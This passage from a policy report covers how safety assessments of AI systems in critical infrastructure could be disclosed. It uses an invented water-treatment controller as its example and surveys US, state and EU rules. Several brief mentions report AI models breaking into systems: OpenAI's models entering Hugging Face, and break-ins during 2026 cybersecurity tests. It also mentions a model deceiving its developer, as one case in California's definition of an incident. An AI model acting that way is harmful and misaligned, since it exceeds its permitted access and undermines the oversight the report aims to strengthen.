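| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing, including whether a review happened | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that a review took place | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake the visit for a pass |
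| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | More work, more risk of exposing weaknesses, and perhaps fewer willing hosts |

One recommendation is for detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affected the conclusions.

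Existing practice is looser. The terms of the OpenAI investigation let the company remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. A broader METR report, which included the Anthropic findings, omitted some supporting context without marking each omission. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed narrower terms, under which a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. But it could still remove commercially sensitive material, which could include almost any bad test result, since a bad result could lose a supplier a sale.

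An exit clause is more worrying than redaction because it lets a company block the findings altogether after seeing them. Suppose ten suppliers host reviews, three reviews go badly, and those three suppliers use their exit clauses. The public then sees seven favorable reports and may conclude that the industry is in good shape. If the contracts require every review to be announced, readers can at least see that three reports are missing. But if some companies also withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a weakness they cannot repair quickly, a missing report does not prove much about any one company.

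The argument for the exit clause is that companies may otherwise refuse to host evaluators, because a bad report could harm their reputation or be used against them in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's findings could reach an opponent's lawyers in the same way. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause would encourage participation, but conclude that evaluators need guarantees that companies cannot block their findings. This seems right for evaluations meant to reassure the public. An evaluation meant only to help a company find its own faults can stay private, as long as the company does not advertise it as independent scrutiny.

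Invited evaluators also depend on the host company to act on their findings. METR's public account of its Anthropic visit describes no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body, though they expect this last step to deter some volunteers. Inspectors in some other industries have a much stronger legal position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and an American slaughterhouse cannot operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors work for agencies with legal powers over the company, and the company cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings.

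There are thousands of utilities and few qualified evaluators, so most utilities could not host a resident evaluator. The supplier of a shared controller is a more practical host. One team there could test the model and its updates on behalf of fifty utilities, although somebody would still have to check each plant's sensors, dose limits and staff. The supplier might prefer an exit clause, but if enough utilities insisted on a report that it could not block as a condition of purchase, it would have to accept one or lose the sales.

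## What do current AI rules publish, and what do they withhold?

Hardly any current rule would require a water utility or its AI supplier to publish a safety report, so the utility would have to negotiate with the supplier to get one published. Most recent AI rules apply to companies that develop frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. The few rules that cover infrastructure operators require less to be published.

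### The federal review of new models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the main federal review of advanced models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

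The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", other organizations that the developer and the government choose together. The order gives agencies no new power to require a license or advance approval.

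Supporters such as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) say the review provides an "early look" at powerful models without requiring licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that it could catch dangerous capabilities sooner, but warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

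The order classifies only the measuring process. It calls for confidentiality around the models that developers hand over, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the agencies finished the framework around August 1 and that the White House chose to show it only to participating companies. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry.

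Outsiders know little about the framework's contents, and only from press reports. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the text, summarized those reports in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs every use. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. A researcher has already used an open model to find new software flaws.

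*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not said which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear how free developers are to decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend two models worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Developers that saw this might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

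More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is a good one, because American bank supervisors keep each bank's rating confidential but publish the criteria, while the White House has withheld the criteria too.

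Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could tune a model to fall just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to who conducts the review, how long it lasts or how officials choose partners.

The government's own testers may also be publishing less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards body NIST, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then released a letter supporting the NSA's role but asking that publication continue as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the center's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe products. A utility could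 use such findings when choosing a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting either.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and a bureau of the Commerce Department. It requested the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program, along with the same information about Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked the agencies to list anything they withheld and to say how much of each document was exempt.

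ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1. The group's *Complaint* (2026) disclaims any interest in the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group favors rigorous testing of frontier models, but its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies before should not expect the public to trust it blindly.

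The group asked the court to order an answer by the end of September, because new models would keep passing through the review while the case went on. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides instead reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the government's letter and its index of the records.

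| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. Exemption 5 covers privileged internal communications, including advice to the president, officials' deliberations and lawyers' advice. The government relied on the 2015 sharing law for Exemption 3, which applies only when another law forbids release.

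The government's case is strongest for the messages about partners. It says the names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Companies usually keep such lists private, which has been the main requirement of Exemption 4 since 2019. The government also warned that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It has not publicly explained the danger, but one plausible risk is theft. A partner may hold a model that is very good at hacking weeks before most defenders have it, and a list of partners would help thieves choose targets. The draft order is ordinary privileged material, since presidents need to receive legal advice in private.

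The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was claiming an exemption that applies only to classified documents. Agencies may classify a document after someone requests it, but the presidential order on classification then requires a senior official to direct or take part in the review of that document. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when.

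Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision, and the framework is a finished policy that the government has shown to outside companies. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar attempt to withhold a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the directive had circulated far beyond the president's close advisers.

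The 2015 sharing law protects threat data and defensive measures, and it doesn't obviously cover a framework that officials wrote or a list of approved customers. But if the court accepts the law as grounds for withholding these documents, the government no longer has to show that it foresees harm from releasing them.

The government could still win, because judges rarely question a sworn statement about classified material. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and there seems to have been none since.

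The answer also left two of the group's questions open. The government cited only the draft order, which it withheld, as the legal authority for both programs. The index lists no record of the terms for companies joining Gold Eagle, so outsiders can't tell whether written terms exist.

### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the same executive order directed the Treasury to work with other agencies, the AI industry and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14. It is meant to prevent duplicate AI searches of the same software, confirm which reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. These goals are sensible because people now find flaws faster than they fix them.

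*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle collects flaws found by AI tools and passes some of them to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's coordinators, who have handled software flaws since 1988, then work with the vendor to fix the flaw and decide when to disclose it. Vendors have some reason to trust the institute with sensitive details because it is a federally funded research center that generally may not compete with private companies.

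Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how companies could join, how it would set priorities or what would keep submissions confidential. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that the 2015 sharing law would protect them. The law protects only submissions that meet its conditions, and it is unclear whether reporting a flaw to a university platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. The firm suggested that companies also consider the PCII label. The law's current extension ends on December 11, and an administration official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed.

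Other doubts concern money and security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. The service also notes that a federal collection of sensitive model details and threat data would itself attract attackers. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That would give operators something useful in return for taking part, which the PCII program rarely did.

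Neither federal program covers an operator's safety assessment. The pre-release review measures whether a general model is good at hacking, not whether a controller doses chlorine correctly or whether staff would notice an error. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, so it might receive a report that an intruder could take over the controller through the supplier's remote connection. It would not handle the 40 minutes of low chlorine during a storm, because no flaw in the code caused them. The executive order tells agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A utility could therefore use a model that the government has reviewed without seeing the findings.

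### California: publication by the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to them, uses outside evaluators and secures its models. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of those risks, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

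Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These terms are better for readers than those of METR's broader report, which did not mark every omission. But no official routinely compares the published and full versions, so an excessive redaction would probably be discovered only if the state attorney general investigated.

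Some documents go only to the state. Large developers regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents. With so few companies, anonymity will be hard to preserve, so the office may have to leave out details that others could learn from.

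The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if someone is hurt. A model deceiving its developer counts if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Most of the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests would probably not have qualified.

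Residents would learn nothing about the hypothetical water controller through SB 53. A model trained on a river's data is far too small to count as a frontier model, and the city is not a developer. An accident at the plant would be an incident under the law only if a frontier model had contributed to it.

California's other relevant law, SB 896 of 2024, deals more directly with infrastructure but requires less of companies. It requires the same emergency office to analyze, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Generative AI produces text, images and similar content, so the term includes the language model that California's grid operator is piloting but not a conventional dosing controller. The office must give the Legislature a high-level summary every year, but the law does not require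 it to publish the full analysis or require operators to send it anything. Without operators' documents, the office could easily have as much trouble finding specific cases of AI in use as the federal agencies did in 2024.

### New York and Montana

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish frameworks but can redact them to a similar extent. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office must issue a report every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million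 for later ones. The act does not cover operators either.

Montana goes further than California and New York in one respect, because its rule applies to operators. The Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict how people use computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part". The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, such as NIST's framework for AI risk. A plan the operator prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the section.

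This would apply to the invented controller, though not to a tool that only advises staff. But the operator doesn't have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, so nobody can count on having it when deciding whether to switch the controller on. The section names no agency to receive the policy, doesn't require publication and sets no penalty of its own. The policy is also likely to describe procedures rather than test results. If a city owned the plant, a resident could still request the policy under the state's public records law, but a private company's customers would probably have no way to read it.

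### The European Union's exception for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act deals with infrastructure AI most directly. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A dosing controller probably qualifies, because the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health. This is arguable, though, because an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as protective parts that a system can function without.

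The supplier does most of the work. It must manage the risks, test the system and write detailed technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years and show to national authorities on request. For infrastructure systems, the supplier checks its own compliance without an outside body. It must give operators instructions that include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Operators must monitor the system, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. For many kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies must also assess the possible effects on people's fundamental rights, but infrastructure systems are exempt.

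The EU AI Act creates a public, searchable database of high-risk systems. Suppliers of infrastructure systems register with national authorities instead, and the Act does not require those national registers to be public. This exception is presumably meant to avoid helping attackers, but it is broader than that purpose requires. A supplier's entry in the public database gives the product's name, its purpose, a short description of how it works and the countries where it is on sale, but not which plants use it. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also register, and their entries would reveal where a product is used, which attackers would struggle to find out elsewhere. The EU could have published the suppliers' entries and kept the operators' entries private.

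Suppliers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Officials who receive the reports must protect trade secrets and security interests, and the Act doesn't require them to publish the reports. A near miss is not a serious incident, so a supplier would not have to report the 40 minutes of low chlorine. Other operators should still hear of some problems, because a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it and inform the operators who use it. This duty applies to every supplier of high-risk AI and is enforced with fines, whereas INPO covers one industry by agreement.

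These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure systems. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then will be subject to the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private water company that installs a controller in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply.

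### The rules compared

The public can now read a good deal about the safety of general-purpose models. But residents learn almost nothing from current AI rules about the AI system at a local plant, mostly because the rules don't require the operator to publish, or even write, an assessment.

| Rule | Who must assess | Who receives it | What the public gets | What happens if nothing is filed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
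| Executive Order 14409 review | Federal agencies test models that developers volunteer | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing so far, including the framework's text | No penalty in the order |
| Gold Eagle | Nobody; companies volunteer software flaws | The clearinghouse, which passes some to VINCE | Possibly descriptions of flaws, through coordinated disclosure | No penalty |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public; the state emergency office for incidents and internal use | Frameworks and risk summaries, with redactions; anonymized yearly incident reports from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
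| California SB 896 | The state emergency office | The Legislature, as a summary | No publication required | No penalty |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The public; a state office for incidents | Frameworks, with redactions; a yearly report from the office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | Operators whose infrastructure an AI system controls | Nobody | No publication required | No penalty in the section |
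| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly suppliers of infrastructure AI | National authorities: registration and incidents, other documents on request | No publication required for infrastructure systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

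## How could one assessment be divided among its readers?

A rule requiring operators to write safety assessments would still leave open who may read them. So far the invented water utility has had to publish either its whole assessment or none of it. Under tiered disclosure, different readers get different amounts of detail from the same assessment, so the utility could give residents one version and the regulator a fuller one. Most proposals for this concern companies that develop large AI models, but much of the reasoning also applies to operators.

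### What researchers have proposed

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. The risk models they discussed set out the steps by which harm could happen, such as the stages of a cyberattack, and give each step a probability. Participants wanted to share the general insights from these models widely, but the detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. Some added that what each reader sees could depend on their security clearance or legal mandate.

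Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. The same is true of much of the water assessment. Any plant can use the finding that storms lead the controller to add too little chlorine, but the exact cloudiness reading at which this plant's controller goes wrong is useful mainly to someone attacking this plant.

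The workshop also discussed what happens to a company that reveals a risk before anyone has a fix. Participants suggested safe harbors (legal protection for people who report in good faith) and a neutral body outside government and industry to receive the reports, modeled on NASA's program for pilots. These were opinions about frontier models, in particular their misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. Jackson and colleagues list tiered disclosure among the subjects that need more research.

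*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a more exact scheme for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By default, researchers who make a safety claim would publish enough for anyone to rerun the test. If that would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence, and the researchers would publish a summary and a justification for what they left out. If even confidential review were impossible, the researchers could still mention the result, but not use it to show that a risk is below a threshold. Reviewers could overrule the researchers' choice among these three options.

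The limit on claims would be a good rule for utilities. If the water utility showed its test results to nobody, it could say that it had tested the controller but not that the tests had shown the controller to be safe. A conference can enforce this rule by rejecting a paper, but residents can't reject their water supplier, so a regulator would have to enforce it, for example by not letting the utility switch the controller on.

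The proposal that comes closest to infrastructure is for independent verification organizations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that these bodies examine organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The company, the regulator and the body overseeing the verifiers would get the full findings. Organizations that deploy a system would get the findings about their own system, and the public would get a structured statement. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets verifiers earn an official designation, but it doesn't require any developer or operator to use a designated verifier.

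Operators would do well to settle disclosure terms before they buy a system. In a Carnegie Endowment study published in December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which have exposed them to cyber threats ever since. They want governments and companies to adopt safeguards now, before AI is so embedded that reversing course costs too much. Disclosure terms also become harder to change once a system is in place. A utility choosing between suppliers can insist on the right to share test results with other customers. Once the controller is running the plant and the staff who used to set doses by hand have left, the utility has much less bargaining power.

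### Dividing the eight parts

The table shows one way to divide the invented assessment, based on Swire's comparison of how much a detail helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. "Other operators" are those that use the same controller. They and the regulator also get everything the public gets.

| Part | The public gets | Other operators also get | The regulator also gets | What would change this |
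| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose and limits | All of it | Nothing more | Nothing more | The utility gives the controller a new task, and publishes a new version first |
| 2. System layout | The fact that the supplier can update the controller remotely | Nothing more | A look at the diagram in the plant, but no copy | The utility replaces the whole network, which makes the old diagram harmless |
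| 3. Hazards | All of it, in general terms | How particular false readings lead to wrong doses | The same as other operators | An incident reveals a new hazard; operators hear first, then the public |
| 4. Test results | Error rates, with storms counted separately | The conditions that produced wrong doses | The full test records | Retraining or an update makes the results outdated, and the utility tests again |
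| 5. Known weaknesses | The controller's limited experience of algal blooms, and what staff do about it | The missing sensor alarm, and how the controller behaves in a bloom | The same, plus the repair plan | All known users add the alarm; the utility then publishes the old fault |
| 6. Safeguards and manual fallback | The fact that there is a dose cap, a second meter and a manual takeover | Problems found in takeover drills | The cap levels, the meter's position and the takeover time | A safeguard fails; the regulator hears at once, and the public after the repair |
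| 7. Incident and near-miss log | The length, cause and outcome of each event | Sensor readings and model version | The full log without staff names | Unsafe water leaves the plant; residents hear immediately |
| 8. Supplier and model version | The supplier's name | The version number and changes since the tests | The same as other operators | All known users install an update; the old number becomes public |

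Parts 1 and 3 are the easiest to publish. Anyone can look up what too little chlorine does, and residents need to know what the controller is allowed to do before they can ask whether it should be allowed to. The system layout in part 2 is the hardest to share. It would greatly help an intruder but be of little use to most residents, or to other utilities, whose networks are different. No copy should leave the utility, because the regulator can inspect the diagram at the plant as easily as in its own office.

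The weaknesses in part 5 belong in different tiers. Other operators should hear about the missing alarm at once, because they probably lack it too, but an intruder could exploit its absence until they have all made repairs. There is less point in hiding the shortage of algal blooms in the training data, since an outsider could guess it from the river's history and the controller's age. Residents should know about the shortage and what the staff do when a bloom starts. An intruder might still try to imitate a bloom with false readings, so the utility should not publish how the controller reacts to one.

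Readers can't judge safeguards without details that also help someone get around them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem for AI developers. A developer can give evaluators only a list of its safeguards, or go as far as sharing thresholds and internal settings, which allow much better testing but do more damage if they leak. In the table, residents get the list and the regulator gets the settings. The regulator could then publish a finding that residents would understand, for example that the staff can take over before badly treated water leaves the plant, without publishing how many minutes the staff need.

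The near-miss log in part 7 would be the most useful to people outside the utility. Residents would learn about the 40 minutes of low chlorine during the storm. The readings from the storm would go only to other operators, because an intruder could fake similar ones. The utility should not share the name of the worker who noticed the problem, so that staff keep reporting such events. If unsafe water reached customers, the utility would have to warn them even if doing so weakened security.

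If many utilities published their version numbers, an attacker could use them to list the vulnerable plants. Hiding the supplier's name would achieve little, because a city's purchases are usually on public record.

Under this division the public would not see the diagram, one unrepaired fault, the version number, or a set of settings and readings, whereas a secrecy label on the whole document could cover all eight parts. But a city utility can withhold these details only if its state's public records law allows it, and an exemption for security plans might not cover the sensor readings from a storm. The state might have to amend its law before the utility could share the readings with other operators without making them public.

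### Four rules for what the utility withholds

However the assessment is divided, the utility would know more than its readers and would have reasons to withhold too much. Four rules could limit this, though each has a drawback.

The utility could be required to give a written reason for every redaction, much as California requires of frontier developers. Bayer's lawyers would probably have marked far fewer pages as sensitive if they had needed to justify each one. A regulator could also challenge a redaction more easily if it came with a reason. Charnock and colleagues add that a finding should never be removed just because it is unfavorable.

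A specific reason for withholding information can give away the secret. For example, "Withheld because the cloudiness sensor has no drift alarm" would reveal a weakness to an intruder. The utility could publish only the kind of harm it fears and give the regulator the specific reason, but the published reasons would soon all look alike, and residents would learn little from them. The rule would therefore work mainly through the regulator, and only if its staff read a sample of the reasons and overruled the bad ones.

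Secrecy could also expire. Participants at the workshop thought that new evidence, such as a novel kind of attack, should trigger updates to a risk model, because a fixed schedule alone can be too slow when things change fast and wasteful when they don't. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI products, similarly recommends that important decisions expire when specified features of the product or its surroundings change. The utility could attach both an event and a date to each withheld passage. It might publish the passage about the missing alarm once every known user has added one, or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

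People can disagree about whether a triggering event has happened, and "incident" is an especially bad trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) pointed out that, four years after Congress passed the law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable one. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California officials said that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Events that leave a record, such as installing an update or closing a repair order, are easier to check. The date can also arrive before the fault is fixed, so the regulator would need the power to extend it, and might start doing so every time.

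A use limit could protect utilities that report their own faults while still letting regulators order repairs and set deadlines. Under PCII, a regulator can't use the protected copy against the utility at all. A narrower limit would stop the regulator only from fining a utility for a fault it reported promptly, unless the utility had caused the fault deliberately or ignored it before. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further for AI developers, who would have to notify a government agency of incidents and then let the agency take part in changing their safety procedures.

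Operators might worry more about the repairs a report could lead to than about a fine. Suppose a utility faces a $50,000 fine for a badly set controller and a $500,000 bill for replacing its sensors. A promise to waive the fine won't persuade many utilities to send a report that could lead to the larger bill. Serious faults therefore probably need a duty to report as well as protection for those who report. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of 76 experts by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce risks such as disruption of critical sectors. The questions were about AI developers rather than operators. They also assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, so the results are better evidence for a duty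 to report than for relying on volunteers.

People harmed by a system would object if the limit also covered their lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible AI developers. If that holds for operators, a careful utility has little need for immunity, though it could still lose a case because of a candid sentence in its own report, as companies fear. A reasonable compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the utility's ordinary logs and emails available to plaintiffs' lawyers, as Congress did for incident reports in a 2022 law.

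Finally, the utility could publish the date of each assessment even when it withholds the content. This would take almost no effort and would reveal a utility that had never done an assessment or had let one lapse. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing only the existence, purpose and dates of a review gives "very limited accountability". Residents may also take a recent date as a sign that the controller passed.

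The date would be more useful if the utility also said whether the controller had changed since then. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluators examined, so an update can make last year's assessment irrelevant. The utility could answer yes or no and keep the version number private. A public list of overdue assessments would also show attackers which utilities are careless. This is a real drawback, but a missed deadline doesn't show anyone how to get in, and without the list nobody outside the regulator could press those utilities to catch up.

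### Hard cases

A public summary can follow all these rules and still be uninformative. A utility could write "The utility tested the controller thoroughly and found that it performs reliably" about a bad controller as easily as about a good one. A useful test of any summary is whether it would read differently if the results had been worse.

Even an accurate number can fail this test. The invented controller gave a dose outside the acceptable range in 0.4% of readings. It sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so about 104 of the 25,920 doses in a 90-day trial were wrong. Suppose that 80 of these came during three days of storms. The error rate was then about 9% of the 864 doses set on those days, and about 0.1% on the other 87 days. A resident who saw only the average would not know that the controller got about one dose in eleven wrong during storms. Publishing the two rates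 separately would give an attacker almost no extra information.

A standard form would help, with fixed questions about the methods, the test conditions, the exclusions and the kind of material withheld. *The Illusion of Evaluation* recommends allowing answers such as "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence", so that nobody has to fill a gap with vague praise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a company publish a summary of its audit, that the auditor attest that the summary is fair, and that disputes about redactions go to arbitration. An auditor paid by the company may judge fairness leniently, but it would at least be risking its own reputation as well as the company's.

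Small operators have a more basic problem. One expert told Utility Dive that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterward (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). A utility without those records has nothing to divide into tiers. Many small operators also could not pay for outside help. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000 in usage fees, according to Charnock and colleagues.

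The supplier could write one assessment of the controller, divided into public and restricted versions, and each utility could add a few pages about its own river, sensors and staff. If the supplier's assessment cost $250,000 (an invented figure) and fifty utilities shared the cost equally, each would pay $5,000. The local pages would still be necessary because a finding from one setting may not hold in another, as Kalkar and colleagues warn. Since the supplier would be assessing its own product, an outside verifier should check the shared part.

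The amount of work could depend on the stakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends this for research, where routine claims would meet a minimum standard and only claims that inform decisions about deployment or governance would meet the full one. Similarly, a village that uses AI to forecast water demand might write a single page, while one that lets AI set the chlorine dose would need a proper assessment. If a village couldn't manage that even with the supplier's help, it probably couldn't supervise the AI either, and it should keep setting the dose by hand.

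Some villages would then miss out on a useful tool because they are poor. Public money could prevent that. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to fund security work by vulnerable groups, including local utilities. Through its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, the Institute for Security and Technology has also set up working groups to bring AI and security specialists together with the people who run essential services.

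The third hard case is a weakness that nobody can fix for years. Suppose the controller's supplier has gone out of business, so nobody can add the missing alarm, and the city can't afford a new controller for four years. The utility would want to keep the fault secret until then, but it would probably become known sooner. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group concerned with the security of industrial equipment, warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defenses can keep up. The group has an interest in emphasizing the threat, but other evidence from 2026 supports its warning.

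The regulator could allow secrecy for one year at a time and check before each renewal that the plant's other protections still work, especially manual takeover. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labor, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in. A plant that could switch to manual control within ten minutes in the first year may have lost the staff who knew how by the fourth. The utility could also publish the number of renewals, so that residents would know how long a serious weakness had gone unfixed, even if they didn't know what it was.

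At some point the regulator would have to refuse another renewal. It would do better to order the utility to use the controller only for advice, with a person making each change to the doses, than to publish the fault immediately. Immediate publication would punish the utility by putting the people who drink the water at risk. Under the order, an intruder who misled the controller would also have to get past that person, so the utility could publish the fault at much less risk. The city would have to pay for extra staff until it could afford a new controller, which would give it a reason to replace the old one sooner.
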